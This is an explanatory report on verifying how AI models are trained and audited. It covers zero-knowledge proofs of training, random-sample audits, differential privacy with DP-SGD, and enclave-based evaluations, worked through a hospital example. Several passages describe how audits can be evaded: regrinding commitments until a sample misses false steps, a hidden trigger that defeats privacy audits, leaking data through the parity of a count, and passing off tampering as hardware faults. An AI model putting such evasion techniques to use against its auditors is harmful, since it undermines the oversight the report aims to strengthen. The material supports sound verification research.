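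*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, which worked for models with tens of millions of weights. According to Liang and colleagues, a later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. VeriLoRA (2026) handled language models with 3 to 13 billion weights by proving only low-rank fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues list its reported proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step on one data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

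Proving is slow partly because graphics processors are fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory over a single step, so it has to work through the model one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte processor.

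One pass through the hospital's notes takes 10,000 steps. At 250 seconds a step, the proofs take

10,000 × 250 = 2,500,000 seconds

or about 29 days. If proving is a thousand times slower than training, the training itself takes about 42 minutes. The hospital made three passes, so it would need about 87 days for the full proof.

This is slow but not necessarily expensive. Each step has its own proof, so 30 processors could finish in about three days. At $2 an hour per processor, the total would be roughly $4,200. But these timings are for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and a batch of 100 notes probably contains much more text, so the real cost could be many times higher.

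Xia and colleagues also ran VeriLoRA themselves. Proving one training step of a 7-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, close to the published figures. But they measured a much faster time than the published one for an ordinary step without a proof, so proving took 11,100 times as long as training. At that ratio, the hospital's 29 days of proving would cover less than four minutes of training.

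Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than producing it. With Akgül and colleagues' system, a laptop checked the final folded proof, a file of about 4 megabytes, in 0.18 seconds. Folding saves the auditor from checking each step's proof separately. Checking a single VeriLoRA step took Xia and colleagues about 40 seconds, so an auditor who received 30,000 such proofs would need two weeks.

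Akgül and colleagues also report faster proving, at 16.8 seconds per step for rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. They used two to four processors and don't give the model's size, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from a better method.

Long proving times can delay erasure, because the hospital must keep a note until it has proved the steps that used it. If a patient asks for deletion halfway through, the hospital could prove the three steps that used her note next, in about 12 minutes, and then delete the note. It would need saved copies of the model from just before those steps. With LoRA these copies are small, since only B and A change.

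Proving may get faster, but not automatically. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to a program that proves language model answers, and its proving time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed for speeding up proofs, only three had results for any neural network. Proofs about running models are further ahead than proofs about training them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a system that took about 72 times as long to prove the output of a 400-billion-weight model as the model takes to process a prompt.

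### Proving a random sample of steps

The hospital could save most of the work by committing to every step but proving only some. Suppose 1 per cent of its steps are false and the auditor picks 300 at random. The chance that she misses all the false ones is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

so she finds at least one with about 95 per cent probability. At 250 seconds each, 300 proofs take 21 hours instead of 87 days.

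As with replay, sampling does little to protect one patient whose note appears in only three of the 30,000 steps. The auditor would have to pick around 19,000 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of those three, so the hospital might as well prove all 30,000.

The auditor must also choose the steps after the hospital has committed to them, and the hospital must not control the choice. Many proof systems save a round of messages by calculating the "random" choice from a hash of the commitments. That is safe when a cheater's chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 2¹²⁸, but not when it is 1 in 20. The hospital could keep slightly changing its commitments until the sample missed every false step, which would take about 20 attempts on average. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* chooses a few blocks of a model in a similar way and proves those. According to *FlashProve-Next*,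 a cheater could find a favourable selection in that system in 12.5 milliseconds, so the random numbers have to come from an outside source.

### A proposal for the largest models

Fine-tuning changes a model that someone else has already trained. The original training, called pre-training, is far larger and interests governments more. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators depend on companies to report the number.

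*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive and would reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), accept that this fairly describes existing methods, but argue that a different design could limit the slowdown to 2 to 10 per cent. Most of the saving comes from proving only a small sample of the work, so the two figures describe different tasks.

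The design works as follows:

1. **Before training**, the developer publishes a hash that commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them.
2. **During training**, the developer's processors compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The developer links these roots in a hash chain.
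3. **On the network**, a device that belongs to the auditor copies and hashes the messages between the computers. Without this independent witness, the developer could make up a consistent record of training that never happened.
4. **When challenged**, the developer reruns a step that the auditor has chosen and proves that randomly selected values follow the declared procedure. They must also match the published roots and, where the values crossed the network, the auditor's own record.

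The auditor checks 4,605 random values within a challenged calculation. If 1 per cent of the values are wrong, her chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one value in a thousand is wrong, she needs about 46,000 checks for the same confidence. These figures apply only once she has picked a false step, and the chance of that is calculated the same way as for the hospital.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the processors did, rather than a rounded copy. It also keeps the training procedure private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that other proofs of training don't hide the procedure, because the public checking program contains it. With this proof, the auditor would learn only the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

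A developer could also commit in advance to a limit on the total number of operations. Each step's proof would add to a running total and show that the total was still below the limit. Random checks would easily catch some forms of cheating. If a company trained on twice as much data as it had declared, each randomly checked input would have a 50 per cent chance of being undeclared, so seven checks would have a 99.2 per cent chance of exposing the company.

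Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making the processors' results exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% of training cost |
| Computing the Merkle roots | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% |
| Proving one full step | $14,000, or 7 hours on 1,024 processors |
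| Proving a single operation | About $12 |
| All challenges in a suggested mix | $326,000, or 0.33% |

The suggested mix includes only 10 full steps out of 100,000, along with 10,000 single operations and some challenges of intermediate size. Checking 300 full steps would cost $4.2 million, which may still be acceptable for a treaty between states but would be a noticeable expense for a company.

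Nobody has built the system or measured its total overhead. The researchers measured the overhead of making results repeatable, but only for a model with 7 billion weights running on eight processors, and estimated the rest. They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months if researchers in several fields make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a language model with even a million weights. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

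Hardware faults are another open problem. A run of this size would probably have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a processor gives a wrong result without reporting it. An auditor who finds one can't easily tell it from cheating, and a developer could disguise deliberate changes as faults.

The design also doesn't yet cover much of current practice, including mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers) and training across several data centres. The auditor's device also can't detect messages between processors inside the same computer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can address these gaps later. Until they do, a developer could prove how it pre-trained a model and then change the model substantially in a stage that nobody checks.

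MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar combination of network taps, early commitments and random samples. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, would prefer to rerun the samples on isolated computers and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B". If both sides trust its manufacturer, trusted hardware is another option that needs much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs.

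### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the hospital trained on the data it committed to, but not that it was allowed to use that data. The proof works the same way whether or not a patient refused to let their note be used. The hospital could prove that the dataset contains nobody on a list of refusals, but someone else would have to vouch for the list. If the ethics board collected the refusals itself and signed a commitment to them, the hospital couldn't leave names out unnoticed.

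A proof of every training step rules out undeclared data during those steps, but not before them. The purchased model may already have been trained on pirated books or another hospital's records. The hospital could also have trained a separate model on the notes of patients who refused, used it to write 62,000 artificial notes, and added these to the dataset under invented patient numbers. Every training step would follow the declared procedure, but the final model would still have learned from those patients' notes. The auditor also needs evidence that the model in the proof is the one that writes the emails.

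The software that makes or checks the proof can be wrong too. Xia and colleagues found that one version of a well-known prover didn't tie the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. Some commitment schemes also need special starting parameters, and whoever generates them may keep a secret that makes forgery possible. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* generated its own parameters, which is fine for measuring speed but not for an audit. The hospital and the auditor would need parameters from a public procedure that neither controls.

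Even a perfect proof can harm privacy if the fact it proves reveals private information. Suppose an auditor asks how many notes in notes-v4 came from the HIV clinic, and the hospital proves that the answer is 8,214. After the hospital deletes patient 448213's note, the auditor asks the same question about notes-v5 and receives a proof that the answer is 8,213. Both proofs are zero-knowledge, but anyone who knows whose note was deleted can work out her diagnosis from the two answers.

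## Differential privacy and the evidence it removes

The hospital's two counts of notes from its HIV clinic, 8,214 and 8,213, revealed a patient's diagnosis because both were exact. If the hospital had added a small random number to each count, it might have reported 8,215 and 8,212, and nobody could have told whether the difference came from her note or from chance. Differential privacy measures how much protection such randomness gives.

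The hospital could use differential privacy to publish statistics from its agent's logs, such as how many summaries doctors had to correct. It could also use it to train its language model so that no single patient's note has much effect on the result. The second use is harder, and it changes what a patient can later prove.

### The definition

Suppose A is a procedure that involves chance, such as a noisy count or a training run. Let D be a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's data removed, added or replaced. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

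Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0.1, that person's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 times, and at ε = 8 it is 2,981 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

The hospital could add Laplace noise to a count. This noise is usually close to zero and has an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the hospital's answers would typically be off by one note in 8,214.

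The hospital should choose a δ much smaller than one in a million. That value is one divided by the size of its dataset, a popular choice according to *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024), but a procedure that published one randomly chosen note in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the hospital protects each note separately at ε = 0.5, a patient with four notes has a weaker guarantee of ε = 2. Protecting all of her notes together gives her stronger protection but requires more noise. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a mention of her illness in her sister's file, because the hospital would have counted that as her sister's data.

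### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD is the usual way to train with differential privacy. It changes the ordinary training step in two places:

1. **Sample.** The software picks each note for the batch at random, with a probability of l/n. For an average batch of l = 100 from n = 1,000,000 notes, that is one in 10,000.
2. **Compute a gradient for each note.** The gradient gᵢ shows how note i alone would change the weights. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average.
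3. **Clip.** The software shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C:

   ĝᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

   If C = 1 and a model with two weights has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, the result is (0.6, 0.8).
4. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σC for each weight, and divides by l:

   g̃ = (ĝ₁ + ĝ₂ + … + noise) / l

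5. **Update.** The new weights are W − η · g̃, where η is the step size.

Without clipping, one unusual note could dominate the update, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. With C = 1 and a batch of 100, no note can move the average by more than 0.01. If σ = 1.1, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.011, enough to blur that contribution.

The disadvantage is that every weight gets its own noise. Suppose the hospital trains only the 65,536 weights that low-rank fine-tuning adds beside one large matrix. The combined noise has a length of about 0.011 × √65,536 = 2.8, while the average gradient can't be longer than 1, so the noise obscures the useful signal. With batches of 10,000 notes, the length of the combined noise would fall to 0.028. Private training therefore works best with very large batches, which require more computing.

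### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little more, so the developer has to add up the losses, which is called privacy accounting. One common method gives each step a cost ε_α and converts the total after T steps into an ordinary epsilon:

ε = the smallest value, over all α > 1, of T · ε_α + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

α sets how heavily the calculation weighs rare but revealing results. If every note took part in every step, ε_α would be α/(2σ²) per step. With σ = 2 and δ = one in a million, one step gives ε = 2.75 and four steps give 5.76. Doubling the noise to σ = 4 brings four steps back to 2.75, so keeping ε the same over four times as many steps requires twice as much noise.

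Random sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step, because most steps don't use a given note and an outsider doesn't know which ones do. The hospital must therefore keep its choice of batches secret. If it published the seed for its batches, as the public version of Verifiable Fine-Tuning requires, it would lose this benefit.

### The limit on membership tests

The definition of differential privacy directly limits how well any membership inference test can work. Let S be all the models for which a test answers "yes, her note was used". The true-positive rate is the chance of a yes when the hospital did use the note, Pr[A(D) ∈ S]. The false-positive rate is the chance of a yes when it didn't, Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives

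true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose a court accepts a test only if it would wrongly accuse 1 per cent of innocent hospitals. With a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981 per cent, which is above 100 per cent and so sets no limit. The 99.97 per cent figure comes from applying the definition to the answer "no" instead, and is no more useful.

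The limit holds for every test, including ones nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows all the other notes. But it is only an upper bound, so a model with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee that.

### What a patient can no longer prove

Suppose a patient refused research use of her only note, but the hospital trained a model on it anyway, with differential privacy at ε = 1. If she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the hospital used her note, the best possible test of the model could raise that to at most 73 per cent. In most cases she would learn almost nothing from the test. The hospital couldn't use the model to clear itself either, because a model trained without her note would behave in nearly the same way.

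The same property protects her from an employer or insurer who wants to know whether she was a patient. No setting of ε hides her note from strangers while leaving it visible to her and her lawyer, because they can all run the same tests on the model.

She can get a definite answer only from the training record. The hospital would need to have committed to its notes before the dispute and have evidence that it trained the model on those notes and no others. That record is as sensitive as the model would have been without the noise, so the hospital should give the answer about her note only to her or someone acting for her.

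The hospital also has a legal reason to remove the evidence from the model. A low epsilon would support a claim that the model is anonymous under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, in which case the hospital might not have to retrain it whenever a patient asks for their data to be erased. Regulators who accept that claim should require a reliable training record in return.

Differential privacy leaves more evidence about a group than about an individual. If the hospital had left in all 62,000 notes from patients who refused, a test at the ε = 1 limit would flag about 1,690 of them, compared with about 620 if it had left them out. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Together, the patients could show that the hospital had probably used their notes, but no single patient could show that it had used hers. Real tests are weaker than the limit, and the patients would still have to establish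 the false-positive rate.

Writers of long works are in a similar position if the developer protects each short passage separately. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 passages of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2 for each passage, the guarantee for the whole novel is ε = 254, which is too weak to provide any meaningful protection. A poet with one short poem in the data would have much less chance of proving its use.

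### The largest private language models

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, seems to be the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences.

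The model is clearly worse than an ordinary one of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

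Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The loss of usefulness is greatest on facts, probably because many facts appear in only a few places in the data, and differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from each place.

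Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount.

Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know" it. This is a good informal description of the missing evidence, but it is stronger than the formal guarantee, since ε = 2 allows one sequence to make a response up to 7.4 times as likely. The guarantee also treats each copy of a repeated text as a separate sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and a private fact in a repeated document would have had much weaker protection.

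*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Researchers don't seem to have released a larger one since. VaultGemma was still the main example in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used it in September.

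### Private fine-tuning

The hospital could use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which takes much less computation. Its patients would then have a guarantee, but the people in the supplier's original training data would not. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the purchased model may already have memorised personal information.

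Results are more encouraging for private fine-tuning than for private training from scratch. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) fine-tuned code-writing models at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. These models solved about as many programming tasks as models fine-tuned without privacy and memorised less, but they were slightly worse at predicting text.

*LLM-CEG* (2026) is closer to the hospital's case because it fine-tuned models on clinical text. On general sentences, the ordinary model had a perplexity (prediction error) of 180, while the private models scored between 120 and 122 at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. The private models did better because the ordinary one had fitted the clinical text too closely. This is weak evidence for the hospital, since the test used only 50 sentences and none was clinical.

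The hospital would have to measure mistakes in the summaries themselves, especially for rare diseases. If only three patients in the collection have a condition, a model that can't learn much from any one of them may write worse summaries for the next patient who has it.

### Why a privacy claim needs an audit

A patient can't tell from the model whether the hospital added the noise. The hospital has a reason to add less than it promised, because noise makes the model worse. It could also make an honest mistake. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that sampling, clipping, noise and accounting all complicate the training software, and that errors in them are hard to detect.

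One way to check is to attack the model and see how much it leaks. An auditor runs a membership test on notes that were in the training data and notes that weren't, then turns the limit around:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If the test has a true-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6. (A real audit also has to allow for chance in the measured rates.) This result would disprove a claim by the hospital that ε = 1. It would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but wouldn't confirm it, because a better attack might find more leakage. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that found ε to be at least 1.6 for training with a stated limit of 8.

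Closing that gap takes a lot of computation or intrusive access to training. Some audits trained models millions of times, and others needed to see the model's intermediate updates. *UniAud* (2025) is one of the newer methods that need only a single training run, but these also give only a lower bound on the leakage.

A dishonest developer can defeat this kind of audit. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a developer can build a hidden trigger into a private system that reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key. An auditor without the key can't distinguish this system from an honest one, no matter how many queries she sends. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Empirical audits can therefore find bugs and disprove false claims, but they can't certify that a model is private.

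### Proofs of private training

The alternative is to prove that the developer followed DP-SGD. Confidential-DPproof, built by Shamsabadi and colleagues, does this with a zero-knowledge proof. The hospital would commit to its data, agree on the settings with the auditor, and prove that it sampled, clipped and added noise correctly at every step. The auditor could then calculate ε from the settings without seeing the notes or the model.

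The noise creates a problem that ordinary proofs of training don't have, because neither the hospital nor the auditor can be allowed to choose it. If the hospital chose the noise, it could pick very small numbers, or train many times and keep the run whose noise did the least damage, and each number would still look like a possible random draw. The auditor mustn't even see the noise, because anyone who knew it could subtract it and recover information about the notes.

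Confidential-DPproof solves this by generating a seed that neither side controls:

1. The hospital picks a secret random number k and commits to it.
2. The auditor picks a random number r and sends it to the hospital.
3. The hospital calculates the seed s = k ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two numbers' binary digits differ and 0 elsewhere.

For example, k = 1010 and r = 0110 give s = 1100. The hospital can't control s because it fixed k before it saw r, and the auditor can't work out s because she never learns k. The hospital then generates all its noise from s and proves that it did so.

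Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They reached 80 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.18 in 4 hours, 88 per cent at 0.28 in 25 hours, and 91 per cent at 0.55 in about 100 hours. The proof covered only the last and simplest part of the model, a logistic regression, which is a basic statistical classifier. It classified each picture using features extracted by a network that the researchers had already trained on public images. The software also shuffled the data instead of sampling each example independently, so the training doesn't quite match the method they used to calculate ε.

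Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP*, which they published in 2026, extend the idea to neural networks. Their system proves each step separately and combines the proofs into one file of about 4 kilobytes. They report these results for 20 batches on one processor core:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3.2 milliseconds |
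| Four-layer image network | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 milliseconds |
| ResNet18, a larger image network | 11,173,962 | 86 minutes | 5.0 milliseconds |

All three models have the same ε, 2.92, because ε depends on the noise, the sampling and the number of steps, not on model size. Checking stayed fast in longer runs, taking at most 30 milliseconds.

Proving is far too slow for the hospital. For ResNet18, it takes more than 8 seconds per picture, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take nearly five days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, three passes through a million notes with an 8-billion-weight model would take more than 500 years on one core. Using many processors would help, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues say memory is the main obstacle to larger runs.

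VeriDP also changes how the seed works. The hospital calculates r itself by hashing its commitment to k together with the step number, the batch and the dataset's Merkle root. This means no auditor has to be online, but the hospital could privately try thousands of values of k and publish only the commitment that gave the most convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge a remaining risk of this kind and suggest adding public random numbers from an outside source. An audit should require these numbers, and they should be drawn only after the hospital has published its commitment.

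The VeriDP paper is unclear about whether the system's proof covers the privacy accounting. One part describes the accounting as part of the proof, but the limitations section lists it as something the system doesn't certify. Either way, the auditor can repeat the calculation because the settings are public.

Neither system checks what the hospital did to the data before committing to it. If staff had copied one patient's diagnosis into 50 other patients' notes, the proof would still be valid, but the privacy guarantee for each note would no longer protect her.

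Proofs for simpler models can take less computation. Bell and colleagues rely on the fact that checking whether a solution is close to the best one can be much easier than finding it. Their method works for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where training has no misleading local optimum. For a million notes, the auditor would verify one gradient per note and 20 rounds of noise, instead of every step of training. Their test took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. Training a language model isn't a convex problem, so the hospital couldn't use this method for its summaries, but it might use it for a simple model that predicts readmissions.

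Trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program it runs, is already practical for checking privacy guarantees. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses it to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on data from people's phones. Outsiders can now verify the privacy guarantee, and the models are more accurate than those from Google's previous system even though their epsilon is smaller. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) aims to bring similar checks to older graphics processors.

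### Noisy statistics from logs

Publishing statistics from the agent's logs needs much less noise than training a model, because each result is a single number. *PrivCert* (2026) cites Google's work on private statistics about people's use of generative AI. The hospital could publish how many emails its agent sent each month and how many summaries doctors corrected. Adding noise to these counts gives a guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows about a patient, which removing names from log entries does not.

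The hospital first has to limit how much each patient can affect a count. If it counts at most three corrected summaries per patient each month and chooses ε = 1, it needs Laplace noise with an average size of 3. A true count of 310 corrections might become 314, which is accurate enough to show a trend. But for a small ward with two corrections, noise of that size would make the figure useless.

Each repeated publication weakens the guarantee. A patient who appears in the log every month for a year would have a total ε of 12 for this one statistic. To keep her total at 1, the hospital would need to add noise with an average size of 36 each month. It also can't answer the same question again with fresh noise, because anyone could average the answers and recover the true count.

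A reader can't tell from a published number whether the hospital added random noise or changed the figure to suit itself. The hospital could prove that it counted the entries in a committed log and added noise from an unbiased seed, but the proof would cover only the entries that reached the log. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trace work on proofs for noisy queries back to 2015.

These statistics can help investigators notice a widespread fault. If corrections rose from 310 to 620 in the month after the hospital introduced a new model version, the noise couldn't explain the increase, so investigators would know to look at that version.

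Differentially private statistics can't show what happened to one patient. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sent a single email to the wrong doctor in March 2029. The hospital might publish a count of 4 or −2 for misdirected emails that month, whether or not the mistake had happened. More accurate statistics wouldn't solve this, because a figure that reliably revealed one patient's email would violate the privacy guarantee. The count also leaves out the recipient, time and model version. To explain the mistake, investigators need the original log entry, so the hospital has to keep it in a form that someone can read.

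## Audits inside trusted hardware

You can't tell from noisy statistics what happened to one patient, so the original records have to be examined. A program can examine them without any person reading them if it runs in a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. This is an isolated area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner. An auditor supplies the program, the hospital supplies the data, and only the result they agreed on leaves the enclave.

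### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works on current chips. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

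When an enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes in an attestation report. The report also contains a new public key, whose matching private key exists only inside the enclave, and a random number from the person who asked for the report. The public key lets that person send data that only this enclave can read, and the random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

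A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, so the auditor needs the source code. Compiling it must produce exactly the same file every time, so that she can build the program herself and compare hashes. She can't do this for the chip's own firmware, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

### Searching the notes for a forbidden category

Suppose the ethics board had forbidden the hospital to train on psychotherapy notes, and an auditor wants to know whether any got into notes-v4. Nobody labelled these notes, so a program has to recognise them from the text.

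1. The auditor writes a program that uses a small language model to classify each note. The hospital checks that the program releases only a count, and approves it.
2. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave, and the chip signs an attestation report.
3. The hospital and the auditor each check the manufacturer's certificate, their own random number and the program's hash.
4. The hospital encrypts the notes and their salts for the enclave and sends them.
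5. The program recomputes the Merkle root and stops unless it matches 7be1…, the root that the board signed. It then classifies the notes.
6. The enclave releases the count with a signed report that names the program and the root. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

Step 5 prevents the hospital from removing psychotherapy notes just for the audit. If the hospital has since erased a patient's note, it can send the old commitment instead. The root will still match, but the program has to report that it couldn't read one note.

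The count's accuracy depends on the classifier's. If the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary note in 1,000, a collection of a million ordinary notes will produce about 1,000 flags. The enclave could send the positions of the flagged notes to the hospital and only the count to the auditor. The ethics board could then read a sample of the flagged notes.

An auditor may want to hide her program so that the hospital can't prepare future datasets to pass it. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The code could still encode a patient's diagnosis in the count, for example by reporting an odd number if the patient has HIV. Restricting the result to "yes" or "no" limits the leak to one bit per run.

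### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link an audit to the model that people later use. The developer loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. The developer later serves the model from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each user receives a signed record that links the score, the prompt and the reply. With this system, Dr Lind could check that a discharge summary came from the version that passed the audit.

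The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon enclaves without graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to fit it into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the missing graphics processor, since the same compressed model cost $2.61 to $3.01 on ordinary processors without an enclave.

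Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent, so an audit of a compressed model may mislead about the full one. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics processors with their own protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

### Confidential computing on graphics processors

Newer graphics processors have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the processor and encrypts data travelling between chips. Its overhead is far less than fivefold. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two language models on one processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested larger models on up to eight newer processors.

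| Task | Processors | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 7-billion-weight model | One H100 | 15.0% |
| Running a 30-billion-weight model | One H100 | 17.5% |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model, well configured | Four or eight B200s | 1.5 to 3.6% |
| Running a model with unsuitable settings | B200s | 30 to 40% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% |

(Wang and colleagues give the first two losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) Their larger model also reached maximum capacity at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in ordinary mode. A hospital that tested its system under light use might therefore find it too slow at peak times.

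Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. The delay comes from communication, with each command to the graphics processor taking about 12 microseconds longer. Confidential mode made one step take 2.41 times as long when they sent its 181 commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they recorded the commands once and sent them as a single batch. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not check whether the protection holds.

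The hospital could also do its fine-tuning inside an enclave. At the speeds used earlier to estimate how long a zero-knowledge proof would take, its three passes take about two hours without any protection. A 13 per cent overhead from the enclave would add 16 minutes, while the full proof would take about 87 days.

### Trials with outside evaluators

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the software PySyft, has run several trials in which outsiders used private data or models without seeing them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes one from 2023, in which researchers studied data about viewing on the French video platform Dailymotion.

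In 2024, OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

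The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on Google DeepMind's website in August. The evaluation group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with dangerous prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Both tests hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

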